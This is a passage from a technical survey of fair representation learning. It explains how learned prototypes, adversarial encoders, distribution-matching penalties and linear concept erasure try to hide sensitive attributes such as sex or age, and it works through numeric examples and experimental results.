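The proof assumes that decisions depend only on Z and possibly chance. If the user also has other data W, T must be the distance between the groups' joint distributions of Z and W. For the credit bureau's two coin-toss representations, T was 0 for each one alone and 1 for the two together.

The producer can predict the combined distance from the separate ones only in special cases. If Z and W are unrelated within each group, the combined distance is at most the sum of the two. A lender that added postcodes (distance 0.70) to the three-valued Z (distance 0.20) could then produce a gap of between 0.70 and 0.90. The distance may also be larger in a population other than the one the producer measured.

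T covers only the groups that the producer compared. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a job, and Z is 1 for white men and Black women and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex and half of each race have Z = 1, so the distance is zero for both sex and race. But an employer that hires everyone with Z = 1 hires all the white men and none of the Black men.

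The producer can prevent this by treating every combination as a separate group, as Feldman and colleagues suggest for their repair method. The number of comparisons then grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands make 30 groups and 435 pairs, and some groups may be too small for reliable estimates. The version of the mutual information limit that Gupta and colleagues derive for several groups also becomes weaker as the smallest group shrinks.

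### Similar people and different decisions

Parity between groups also does not ensure that similar individuals are treated similarly. In a hiring example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the selection rate is 0.33 for both men and women, but some similar applicants still receive very different predictions. The individual fairness constraint of Dwork and colleagues rules this out, but it does not guarantee parity when the groups differ overall. A decision-maker may then have to choose between individual fairness and parity.

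*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for why the two kinds of fairness conflict. Suppose a model's scores depend on group membership, S, and someone adjusts them as little as possible to remove that dependence. The adjustment has to treat the groups differently, so two people with the same features and original score can end up with different scores because of their group. Feldman and colleagues' repair had this effect on two people who both earned $60,000.

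An encoder that does not use a new person's S treats identical records the same, but it can still separate people who are nearly identical. Suppose three people in group B earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three in group A earn $41,000, $51,000 and $61,000. A lender that wants to approve the highest earner in each group must approve the person earning $40,000 and refuse the one earning $41,000. It could treat all six alike by holding a lottery, but then it would ignore income.

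McNamara and colleagues limit how much cleaning the data can disrupt the similar treatment of similar people. Suppose the cleaned record is within a distance ε of the original for all but a share δ of people. If a rule treats similar people similarly on the original data, applying it to the cleaned data will give overly different decisions to at most a share 2δ of randomly chosen pairs, provided the definition of "similar" is relaxed by 2ε. With δ = 5%, that is at most one pair in ten. However, this guarantee covers only that particular rule, which the user doesn't have to use, while the limit on the parity gap applies to any rule the user chooses.

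Gupta and colleagues argue that hiding S at least prevents the abuse that Hardt and colleagues described, in which a lender chooses good borrowers in one group and holds a lottery in the other. A user who cannot tell the groups apart cannot apply different standards to them. But the producer of Z still could. An encoder could give Z = 1 to 100 good borrowers among the 200 people in group A, and to 50 people drawn by lottery from the 100 in group B. T would be zero, and a lender that approved everyone with Z = 1 would carry out the abuse without knowing it. To detect this, someone would need both S and Y to check how well Z predicts repayment within each group.

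## The first learned representation: mapping people to prototypes

To limit the parity gap of every classifier, a data producer needs an encoder that makes the groups' distributions over Z match while keeping Z useful. Zemel and colleagues' Learned Fair Representations (LFR) was the first published method for learning such an encoder from data.

The researchers first tried to train an encoder against an adversary. Pitassi and Zemel (2019) recall in their lecture slides, *Approaches to Fair Classification*, that alternating between the two was unstable. The researchers settled on a simpler design in which Z has only K possible values, so that they could compare the groups value by value.

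### Soft assignment to prototypes

The K values stand for K prototypes, v₁, v₂ and so on. A prototype is an invented person with a value for every feature in X. The encoder gives each real person a probability for every prototype, and nearer prototypes get higher probabilities:

Mₖ(x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

d(x, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

The number αᵢ sets how much feature i counts towards the distance. Suppose income, in tens of thousands of dollars, is the only feature, with α = 1 and prototypes at 3 and 5. An applicant who earns $35,000 has x = 3.5, so the two distances are 0.25 and 2.25. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.78 and 0.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

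Zemel and colleagues give each group its own α, because a feature can mean different things in different groups. High grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports may predict it better in another. In the Adult dataset, α differed most between men and women for the feature recording whether a person had never married.

### The three terms of the objective

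Training looks for the prototypes, the α values and a prediction wₖ for each prototype that together minimise

L = Az × Lz + Ax × Lx + Ay × Ly

where Az, Ax and Ay are weights that the producer chooses. Let Mₖ(A) and Mₖ(B) be the average probability of prototype k in each group. The three terms are

Lz = Σₖ | Mₖ(A) − Mₖ(B) |

Lx = Σ (x − x̂)², where x̂ = Σₖ Mₖ(x) vₖ

Ly = Σ [ −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ], where ŷ = Σₖ Mₖ(x) wₖ

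Lz measures how unevenly the groups use the prototypes. Lx measures the error in reconstructing people's features from their probabilities, and Ly measures the error in predicting their labels. Both Lx and Ly are sums over everyone in the training data. For the applicant who earns $35,000, the reconstructed income is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 5 = 3.24, or $32,400. If the prototypes' predictions are 0.4 and 0.9, the applicant's score ŷ is 0.88 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.46.

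| Weight | Effect of raising it | Result if only this term counts |
|---|---|---|
| Az | The groups' average probabilities move closer together | All prototypes can sit at the same point, which makes Z useless |
| Ax | Z keeps more of X, including details that only other tasks need | Ordinary clustering, which keeps traces of S along with everything else |
| Ay | Z predicts Y better | Prototypes sort people by likely outcome, so differences in base rates show up in Z |

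The right weights depend on the size of the dataset, because Lx and Ly are sums that grow with the number of people, while Lz is never more than 2. A producer that moves from 1,000 records to 100,000 therefore has to raise Az or replace the sums with averages.

Zemel and colleagues fixed Ax at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, as well as Az = 0. They also compared 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that more prototypes improved accuracy but reduced fairness.

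Software packages use different defaults. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses five prototypes and weights of 50 for parity, 1 for prediction and 0.01 for reconstruction. Fairlearn uses two prototypes, sets all three weights to 1, and omits Ly if the producer has no labels. Two researchers who test "LFR" at default settings may therefore be testing very different encoders.

### Experiments on three datasets

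Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German Credit (1,000 records), Adult (45,222) and Heritage Health (147,473). The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult and age in the other two. They compared it with three rivals:

- logistic regression with no fairness constraint
- a naive Bayes classifier trained on labels that Kamiran and Calders' massaging had changed, in four variants
- logistic regression with a penalty on the mutual information between predictions and S, which Kamishima and colleagues had proposed in 2011.

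"Learning Fair Representations" measured discrimination as the difference between the two groups' average scores ŷ. It used validation data to choose each method's settings in two ways, first by picking the model with the least discrimination and then by picking the model with the largest value of accuracy minus discrimination.

Under both rules, LFR reduced discrimination to very low levels on all three datasets and kept accuracy fairly high. Naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Heritage Health. The penalised regression was more consistent, but did not match LFR overall. LFR's results surprised the researchers, since it does not directly minimise discrimination in the predictions and must also preserve information about X. LFR also gave the most similar scores to people with similar features.

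The Heritage Health result is weaker evidence than the other two. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) reran the method on the same data and noted that only 15% of the patients were hospitalized. Every classifier they tried seemed to predict "no" for everyone. Such a classifier is 85% accurate and has no discrimination, so it scores well under either selection rule.

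Zemel and colleagues also tested how much the representation revealed about S. A linear model that predicted S from the prototype probabilities did much worse than one that used the original features. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference between men's and women's average probabilities for any prototype was 0.0027. The researchers concluded that Z had "essentially forgotten" S.

A last experiment tested whether the same representation could serve a second task. The researchers removed age from the Adult features, trained the encoder with income as Y and sex as S, and then trained a linear model to predict age from the prototype probabilities. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model using the original features, and its discrimination was more than 97% lower. The encoder was not trained to predict age, so the result supports the idea that one party can clean data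 for others without knowing how they will use it. But the experiment covered only one new task and one type of classifier, the linear type, for which parity is easiest to guarantee.

### What the proof covers

Zemel and colleagues proved that equal average probabilities lead to equal average scores. If Mₖ(A) = Mₖ(B) for every prototype, then

average ŷ in group A = Σₖ Mₖ(A) wₖ = Σₖ Mₖ(B) wₖ = average ŷ in group B

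This holds for any values of wₖ, so a user can replace the producer's predictions with others for a new task. But the score must be a weighted sum of the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the property "follows from the linear classification approach", but also say that the representation can make any classification algorithm fair.

An example with two prototypes shows why that broader claim fails.

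| People | Probability of prototype 1 | Probability of prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of group B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The other half of group B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The averages are 0.5 in both groups, so Lz is zero. Yet a lender that approves anyone whose two probabilities differ approves all of group B and none of group A, a gap of 1.0. A small decision tree can learn this rule. Louizos and colleagues, who include Zemel, noted that the penalty compares only averages, so it misses other differences between the distributions, such as their spread. On Adult, they found that a random forest could still predict S from the prototype representation (a later section covers such tests).

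Even a linear score can produce a gap in approval rates once the lender applies a threshold. Suppose the score is a person's probability for prototype 1. Everyone in group A has a score of 0.51, while in group B, 96% of people have a score of 0.49 and the other 4% have 0.99. Both groups average 0.51, so discrimination would be zero by the measure used in the 2013 experiments. But if the lender approves scores of at least 0.5, it approves all of group A and 4% of group B, a gap of 0.96.

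Average scores equal approval rates only if the lender approves each person at random with probability ŷ, which few lenders would do. Later, Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, computed discrimination from yes-or-no decisions instead, and Louizos and colleagues reported it for both decisions and scores. According to *BiMi Sheets*, methods designed for yes-or-no decisions do worse on scores than methods designed for scores.

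The probabilities can also reveal the original features. In the income example, the definition of Mₖ(x) gives

ln(M₁ / M₂) = (x − 5)² − (x − 3)² = 16 − 4x

For the applicant with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the left side is about 2, so x = 3.5, the exact income that the encoder was supposed to replace. A lender can exploit this even without knowing the prototypes, because the probability of prototype 1 falls steadily as income rises, so a threshold on that probability works like a threshold on income.

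With more features, the squared terms still cancel if both groups share the same α. Each prototype after the first then gives one linear equation in the features. If there are more prototypes than features, a user who knows the prototypes and α can usually solve for all of X.

### Releasing one prototype at random

The producer can close these gaps by having the encoder draw one prototype at random for each person, according to that person's probabilities, and release only that prototype's number. The mappings of Dwork and colleagues work the same way.

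Now Z has K possible values, and the share of group A with the value k is Mₖ(A). The total variation distance between the groups is therefore

T = ½ × Lz

and this limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier, linear or not. Any rule based on the number alone is a weighted sum of the kind that the 2013 proof covers.

In the example with two prototypes, half of each group now receives the number 1 and half the number 2, so knowing Z doesn't help predict S. On Adult, the largest imbalance was 0.0027. In the sample where it was measured, an imbalance of that size would limit every classifier's gap to about 0.014 with 10 prototypes and 0.041 with 30.

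The 2013 paper defines Z as the index of a prototype, and its argument that Z contains little information about S is correct for that index. In the transfer test, however, the researchers gave the linear model the prototype probabilities. Fairlearn also returns the probabilities, so its users don't get the stronger guarantee unless they use those probabilities to draw a prototype themselves.

Releasing the number of each person's most likely prototype cannot replace a random draw. In the threshold example, that number would be 1 for everyone in group A but only 4% of group B.

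A random draw discards detail that helps prediction, and two identical applicants may receive different numbers and therefore different decisions. The producer must also draw only once per person, because repeated draws can reveal the person's group. In the two-prototype example, someone in group A would receive the number 1 in about 10 of 20 draws, and someone in group B in about 18 or about 2. A lender that saw all 20 draws could identify people's groups with a balanced accuracy of about 97%.

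Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, also warn that repeated random decisions about the same person may be inconsistent. But they show that randomness can improve accuracy when parity is required. One of their examples can be restated with eight loan applicants, four in each group. The four in group A have identical features, and three of them will repay. Two applicants in group B have those same features, and one of them will repay. The other two in group B have different features, and both will default.

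Without randomness, a lender must approve everyone in group A or no one, because the group's members look the same. To maintain parity, it must then do the same in group B, and either choice is wrong about four of the eight applicants. If the lender instead approves half of group A by lottery and the two applicants in group B who have the same features, both approval rates are 50% and it makes three errors on average.

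Agarwal and Deshpande call LFR a heuristic with no provable guarantee of accuracy or fairness. They construct random representations that satisfy demographic parity for every classifier, and others that equalise false positive or false negative rates. The best classifier on each is as accurate as the best classifier that meets the same criterion on the original data. However, their construction uses each person's group and assumes that the producer knows the exact distribution of features, groups and labels, which in practice the producer has to estimate.

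### Problems in practice

LFR can be difficult to train. Edwards and Storkey ran it 100 times on each split of their data, with between 5 and 50 prototypes and varying weights. Results depended heavily on the settings and starting values. Training often got stuck, but enough attempts produced good results.

Some parity gaps are also low because the predictions hardly vary. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compared four pre-processing methods with a tool built on AIF360. LFR changed the labels as well as the features, with the following results.

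| Dataset | Positive labels before | Positive labels after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23.9% | 9.5% |
| COMPAS | 53.0% | 3.1% |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 100% |

On German Credit, parity was perfect because everyone had the same label. On Adult, the difference between the groups' positive rates fell from 19.5 percentage points to 4.3, but the lower rate was 0.60 times the higher one, well below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such extreme changes may make the data unusable. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also found that LFR changed the data more than reweighing or Feldman and colleagues' repair did.

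Researchers still use LFR as a baseline, as Kenfack and colleagues did in 2026, but mostly for tabular data. Edwards and Storkey point out that LFR would be extremely difficult to apply to images because it would have to reconstruct each one as a weighted average of a few template images.

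## Neural encoders and the erasure of group information from embeddings

The prototypes of LFR suit a table of borrowers, but not photographs or text. A neural network can compute a richer Z, usually a list of dozens or hundreds of numbers called an embedding. To train the network, the producer runs batches of records through it. After each batch, the producer computes a loss and moves the network's internal settings, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

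The producer therefore needs a loss that measures how much Z reveals about S. With a fixed set of prototypes, it could compare the groups' shares at each value of Z to calculate the total variation distance T, which limits every classifier's parity gap. This doesn't work in an embedding, where hardly any two people have the same Z. Neural methods replace T with a quantity that can be computed from a batch of records, and they differ mainly in which quantity they use.

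### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey revived the adversarial approach that Zemel's team had abandoned. Their design has four networks:

- an encoder that turns X into Z
- a predictor that guesses Y from Z
- a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and S
- an adversary that guesses S from Z.

The decoder receives S separately, so Z can support a good reconstruction without containing S. The combined objective is

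L = α × (prediction loss) + β × (reconstruction loss) + γ × (adversary's score)

In one training step, the encoder, predictor and decoder change their weights to lower L while the adversary stays fixed. The adversary then changes its weights to raise L while the other three stay fixed. A larger γ puts more emphasis on fairness.

Edwards and Storkey scored the adversary by cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability the adversary gave to each person's true group. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* warns that this score can be a poor training signal for the encoder when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. One encoder gives half of group B a value of Z that nobody else has, and another does the same for 60% of group A. Under each encoder, everyone else shares one other value.

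| | Reveals half of group B | Reveals 60% of group A |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversary's cross-entropy (higher looks cleaner) | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| Largest possible parity gap, T | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An encoder trained to raise the cross-entropy would prefer the second option, although it permits a larger gap. The paper's own method, called LAFTR, averages within each group first. If h(Z) is the probability that the adversary gives to group B, its score for demographic parity is

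(average of 1 − h(Z) in group A) + (average of h(Z) in group B) − 1

This score equals T for the best possible adversary. The score for equalized odds adds up the corresponding averages for all four combinations of group and outcome and subtracts 2. For this score, the adversary also receives Y, because the same Z may indicate group A among people who repay and group B among people who default. The score for equal opportunity includes only one of the two outcomes.

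The paper tested all three scores on Adult, with sex as S. When the gaps were small, the score designed for a criterion usually gave the highest accuracy for a given violation of that criterion, and the parity score also did better than cross-entropy. Elsewhere on the curves the advantage was uneven, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

### A test on ten new tasks

The same paper tested whether a representation stays fair when someone uses it for a task the producer did not train for. It used Heritage Health insurance records, with patients divided into two groups at age 70. The producer trained an encoder with the equalized odds adversary and the Charlson Index as Y. The training included the decoder because the adversary would otherwise have removed any information that the original task did not need. It omitted the predictor because doing so worked better in practice.

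The producer then froze the encoder and applied it to data from about 20,000 other patients. A network with one hidden layer and no fairness constraint learned to predict from these representations whether each patient had made an insurance claim for a particular condition. This was repeated for the ten most common conditions, each of which affected between 9% and 60% of patients.

The table gives the average unfairness over the ten tasks, calculated from the paper's result for each one. Unfairness here is the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates.

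| What the new classifier used | Average unfairness |
|---|---|
| The original data | 0.261 |
| Features from an ordinary network | 0.244 |
| Features from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 |
| Features from a network whose adversary saw only predictions and true labels | 0.249 |
| LAFTR's representation | 0.158 |

LAFTR was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks, and it lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transferred representations. (The paper's text gives the average improvement over the original data as about 20%, but its results for the ten tasks imply about 40%.) The third and fourth rows matter most for a data producer. Both networks had learned to predict fairly on the original task, but their internal features were hardly fairer than an ordinary network's when used for another task.

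The test favoured LAFTR in some ways, since all ten tasks concerned the health of similar patients and the encoder received each new patient's age group as an input. The encoder did not remove age completely, as a separate network could still guess the age group slightly better than chance.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

To illustrate the problem, suppose Z is a single number and d is the distance from group A's average to group B's. The adversary multiplies Z by a weight w, and its score is w × d. With a step size of 0.5, the encoder replaces d with d − 0.5w, and the adversary then replaces w with w + 0.5d. Training starts with d = 1 and w = 0.

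| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between groups, d | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Adversary's weight, w | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.40 |

The groups' averages nearly coincide around rounds 3 and 4, but the adversary's weight is largest then, so the encoder pushes the groups past each other. By round 7 they are as far apart as at the start, but in the opposite order. This happens because the encoder responds to the adversary's current rule, which is always slightly out of date, rather than to the distance between the groups.

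The producer can train the adversary for many steps before each encoder step, but this takes longer. LAFTR's score also barely changes when the adversary is confidently wrong, so the gradient does little to correct the adversary. The paper acknowledges that the score can be hard to optimise, and it reports the median result from seven models trained at each setting of γ.

The more serious weakness is that an adversary's score may fall either because the encoder has removed information about S from Z or because the adversary has become worse at finding what remains. Gupta and colleagues point out that adversarial methods minimise a lower bound on the leakage, often based on only a few adversary steps, although the producer needs an upper bound. In their experiments, a simple rescaling made S recoverable from some representations on which an adversary had failed (the next section covers such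 tests).

### Measuring the distance between groups directly

Louizos and colleagues built a variational fair autoencoder that works without an adversary. For each person, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, then draws Z at random from the normal distribution they define. A decoder reconstructs X from Z and S. A penalty keeps each person's distribution close to a standard normal, which limits how much detail Z can hold. Because the decoder already receives S, this limit discourages the encoder from storing S in Z.

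This does not remove every trace of S, so they added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average k within group A) + (average k within group B) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

Suppose everyone in group A has Z = 0, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has 1. Both averages are zero, so a penalty like LFR's, which compares only averages, would be zero. MMD², however, is 1 + 0.57 − 1.21, or about 0.35. At each training step, the producer adds the batch's MMD² to the loss, so the gradient draws the two distributions together without an opponent.

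However, MMD² depends on the scale of Z. If the values in group B were −0.1 and 0.1, it would be less than 0.0001, but a classifier could still identify everyone's group. LAFTR's transfer experiment produced a real case, in which the adversary that received only predictions and labels, combined with a decoder, gave a representation with almost as small an MMD as LAFTR's. A separate network could still predict patients' age groups from it as accurately as from an ordinary network's features.

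*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) compares distributions by their characteristic functions. The characteristic function of Z at a point t is the average of cos(tZ) + i sin(tZ), where i is the square root of −1. Two distributions with the same function at every t are identical. At each step the method draws random values of t, computes the average for each group in the batch and penalises its distance from the value for a standard normal distribution. Each group is therefore matched to a fixed target rather than to another group whose distribution is also changing. The number of values of t the method needs grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

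On German Credit, the method predicted credit risk with 74.6% accuracy, compared with 71% and 72% for two earlier methods. A network trained to predict sex from Z was right 69% of the time, no better than the 70% baseline. This is weak evidence that Z hides sex, because the dataset does not reliably record a borrower's sex. In plots for four other datasets, the method matched or improved on *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2022), which Sinigaglia and colleagues regarded as the strongest earlier approach.

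A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run in reverse, so the producer can calculate how common each value of Z is. In one dimension the rule is

density of Z at z = density of X at x / |rate at which the encoder stretches X near x|

where x is the input that the encoder turns into z. If the encoder doubles every distance, for instance, the density halves. The producer trains one flow per group, passes a batch from each group through its flow and penalises differences between the two densities. It can then compute the best adversary's guess for any z, which is the group with the higher density, and so estimate T.

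This estimate is only as accurate as the producer's estimate of the original density of X, which is hard to get for many features. The method also needs each new person's S to select the right flow, and Z must have as many dimensions as X. Because the flows are reversible, a user who obtained both flows could recover the two original records that any Z might have come from.

### Penalising mutual information

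Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, looked for an upper bound on the mutual information I(Z; S). They started from an identity:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(X; Z | S)

The last term is the information Z gives about X to someone who knows S. The identity holds when the encoder uses only X and random noise, because Z then reveals nothing more about S to someone who knows X.

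The identity holds in the privacy funnel example, where district determines group and income is unrelated to group. If Z is the income, both terms are one bit, so the difference is zero. If Z is the district, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so Z reveals one bit about S.

To be safe, the producer must not underestimate the first term or overestimate the second. Moyer and colleagues estimated the first by measuring how far each person's distribution of Z is from those of the other people in the batch. They estimated the second by measuring how well a decoder could reconstruct X from Z and S, which requires a model of how every feature is distributed.

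Gupta and colleagues bounded the first term with the variational autoencoder's penalty for departing from a standard normal distribution. For the second, they replaced the decoder with a matching task, a technique known as contrastive estimation. The encoder draws a Z for everyone in the batch. For each person, a scoring function f then rates how well the person's record matches their own Z and those of other people in the same group. The estimate of I(X; Z | S) is the average of

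log [ exp(f for the person's own Z) / (average of exp(f) over all the candidates) ]

Suppose there are four candidates, and exp(f) is 9 for the right one and 1 for each of the others. The average is 3, so this person contributes log(9/3) = log 3, or 1.10 nats. Because all the candidates belong to the same group, storing the group in Z does not help identify the right one. The encoder can increase this contribution only by keeping other information about the person.

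They also changed the reward for predicting Y. If the groups have different base rates, Y itself contains information about S, so an encoder that maximises I(Y; Z) will put some of S into Z. Gupta and colleagues instead maximise I(Y; Z | S), by giving the predictor S as an extra input during training. Z then has to supply only what S does not. The full objective is

maximise I(Y; Z | S) − β × [ I(Z; X) − λ × I(X; Z | S) ]

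One training step encodes a batch, estimates the three terms and adjusts all the networks together, since none of them is an opponent.

To compare methods, they varied each one's settings, plotted accuracy against the parity gap and measured the area that each curve covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.307 on Adult, compared with 0.251 for the best competitor, 0.182 for the method of Moyer and colleagues and 0.155 for LAFTR. On Heritage Health, with age in nine categories, their method scored 0.319 and the best competitor 0.202. LAFTR could not be included there because it handles only two groups. Their method also needed less training to adjust. Changing β in small steps and briefly retraining the same model each time took 780 passes through the data, compared with 6,000 for training 30 models from scratch.

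Two details weaken the link to the theory. The expression in the square brackets bounds I(Z; S) only if λ = 1, but Gupta and colleagues usually set λ = 2 because it worked better, so the producer has to recompute the bound after training. They also acknowledge that the reward I(Y; Z | S) can be high when Z is useless on its own. Suppose Z and S are independent fair coin tosses, and Y = 1 exactly when they differ. Someone who knows both Z and S can predict Y perfectly, but a bank that receives only Z learns nothing about repayment.

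### Age and other continuous attributes

Most of these methods divide people into a few groups, so a producer that wants to protect age has to choose cut-offs. *Heritage Health* studies have split age at 65, at 70, or into nine bands. If the only cut-off is 70, a representation can satisfy parity while treating people aged 30 and 60 very differently.

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, avoid cut-offs. They measure how far the distribution of Z at each age lies from the distribution of Z in the whole population, and average this distance over all ages. The matching criterion for a classifier g is

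average over ages s of | E[g | S = s] − E[g] |

A training set may contain only one person of a given exact age, or nobody, so the method estimates the distribution for each person from people of similar ages. For a person aged 40 and a bandwidth of five years, someone aged 41 gets a weight of 0.98, someone aged 45 gets 0.61 and someone aged 60 gets 0.0003, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. For each person, the method computes the MMD between this weighted sample and everyone else in the data. It then averages the results and adds λ times the average to the prediction loss.

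Kong and colleagues chose MMD because it has an exact formula, whereas most other distances would require a separate adversary for each person at every step. They prove that the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of Z. They also prove that a small average distance limits the unfairness of any prediction model that the kernel's functions can approximate closely.

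The guarantee concerns an average over ages, so it can hold even when a small group is treated severely. If a lender refuses everyone over 80, who make up 1% of applicants, and approves half of the applicants at every other age, the criterion is only about 0.01. The criterion also compares average scores, so approval rates may differ across ages after the lender applies a threshold.

### Removing linear traces from a finished embedding

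Many producers start from a large pretrained model, such as BERT for text or CLIP for images, and don't want to train an encoder from scratch. They can use concept erasure to change the model's embeddings, for example to remove traces of the writer's sex from text embeddings.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict S and then removes the direction that the classifier used. If the classifier's weights are w, each embedding z becomes

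z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) × w

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For w = (3, 4) and z = (2, 1), w·z is 10 and w·w is 25, so z′ = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier now gives this person a score of zero, as it does everyone else. INLP trains a new linear classifier on the changed embeddings and repeats the procedure until no linear classifier predicts S. Each round removes another dimension, which may also contain useful information.

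Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula, in *LEACE*. If the groups have the same average embedding, every linear score has the same average in both groups, and a linear model trained to predict S does no better than one that gives everyone the same score. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. For two groups, let d be the difference between their averages, z̄ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Then

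z′ = z − d × [ dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − z̄) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d ]

The number in square brackets differs by exactly 1 between the groups on average, so the formula subtracts the difference d. It can be applied to a new person without knowing their S.

The next table applies the formula to eight people whose embeddings have two coordinates.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1), (5, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) |
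| B | (3, 3), (3, −3), (1, 3), (1, −3) | (3, 3), (3, −3), (3, 3), (3, −3) |

The groups' averages were (4, 0) and (2, 0), and both are now (3, 0). A logistic regression trained to predict S gives everyone a probability of one half. But a decision tree can identify everyone's group correctly by checking whether the second coordinate lies between −2 and 2.

Even a linear rule can discriminate after LEACE. A lender that approves people whose second coordinate is above 2 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Training a logistic regression to predict S would not find this rule, because the rule does not separate the other half of group B from group A. LEACE therefore protects against a user who trains a linear model to guess S, but it does not limit the gap in approval rates that a malicious user can create by choosing a threshold.

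Sinigaglia and colleagues use the same fact in a simplified version of their method, which matches only each group's mean and variance to the target. They knowingly leave S in the representation in a form that logistic regression cannot use.

### Erasure in a larger space

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) applies a linear projection after a nonlinear step. It first computes many new features, each the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a random shift. It then averages these features within each group, removes the directions in which the averages differ, and passes only the remainder to the task's model.

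The eight people above show why this can remove more than LEACE. One possible new feature, the cosine of the second coordinate, is 0.54 for everyone in group A and −0.99 for everyone in group B. This turns a difference in spread into a difference in averages, which a projection can remove.

The method can run on finished embeddings or inside a network during training. During training, each step updates a running average of each group's features, recomputes the projection and trains the rest of the network on its ordinary loss. The producer needs S to build the projection but not to apply it to new people.

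KINDER still does not guarantee independence in general. Its simplest version equalises the groups' averages in the larger space, as LEACE does in the original one, but the groups may still differ there in other ways. The producer can also match variances and higher-order statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only if the chosen statistics are rich enough to distinguish the groups' distributions, or under a model in which groups differ only by shifting, stretching or rotating a common set of embeddings.

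The erasure methods were tested on BERT embeddings of biographies, from which a classifier predicts a person's occupation, and of tweets, from which it predicts sentiment. The gap in the table is the largest difference between groups' true positive rates for any class, in percentage points.

| Method | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
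| BERT alone | 80.9% | 47.3 | 80.1% | 25.6 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 45.5 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 45.2 | 79.9% | 26.3 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 41.5 | 79.2% | 16.7 |

The linear methods had little effect on the gap in true positive rates, and LEACE slightly increased it for tweets. One likely reason is that these methods equalise the groups' overall averages, while the gap in true positive rates is measured among people with the same label. LEACE did slightly better than KINDER on the biographies, as measured by the root mean square of the gaps over all classes.

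On hospital records, KINDER, which trains the model with the projection in place, kept the original model's accuracy of 92.0% and reduced the gap between racial groups from 23.2 to 15.4 points. When the researchers instead replaced the model's final layers with a linear classifier, as the other erasure methods do, accuracy fell to 80.6% and the gap was 22.5 points. In a regression task on the same data, KINDER lowered one network's average error, but the average error for the combination of race, sex and age with the worst predictions rose from 5.55 to 7.01.

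### Giving sensitive information somewhere to go

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) moves S to a separate part of the embedding instead of erasing it. A mask assigns each coordinate to a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, or to a Sensitive Space, which it does not.

The loss includes a kernel measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if two variables are independent. If Z_f and Z_s are the two parts of the embedding, the objective is

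minimise (prediction loss) + (compression loss) + ρ_f × HSIC(Z_f, S) − ρ_s × HSIC(Z_s, S)

The compression loss makes people with the same label similar in the Fair Space and people from the same group similar in the Sensitive Space. Each training step first updates the network with the mask fixed. It then updates the mask with a formula that compares, for each coordinate, the variance among people with the same label (V_y) and among people in the same group (V_s):

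b = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

A coordinate with V_y = 2 and V_s = 6 has b = 0.75 and goes to the Fair Space. One with V_y = 5 and V_s = 1 has b = 0.17 and goes to the Sensitive Space. The method averages b over many batches before applying a cut-off of 0.5.

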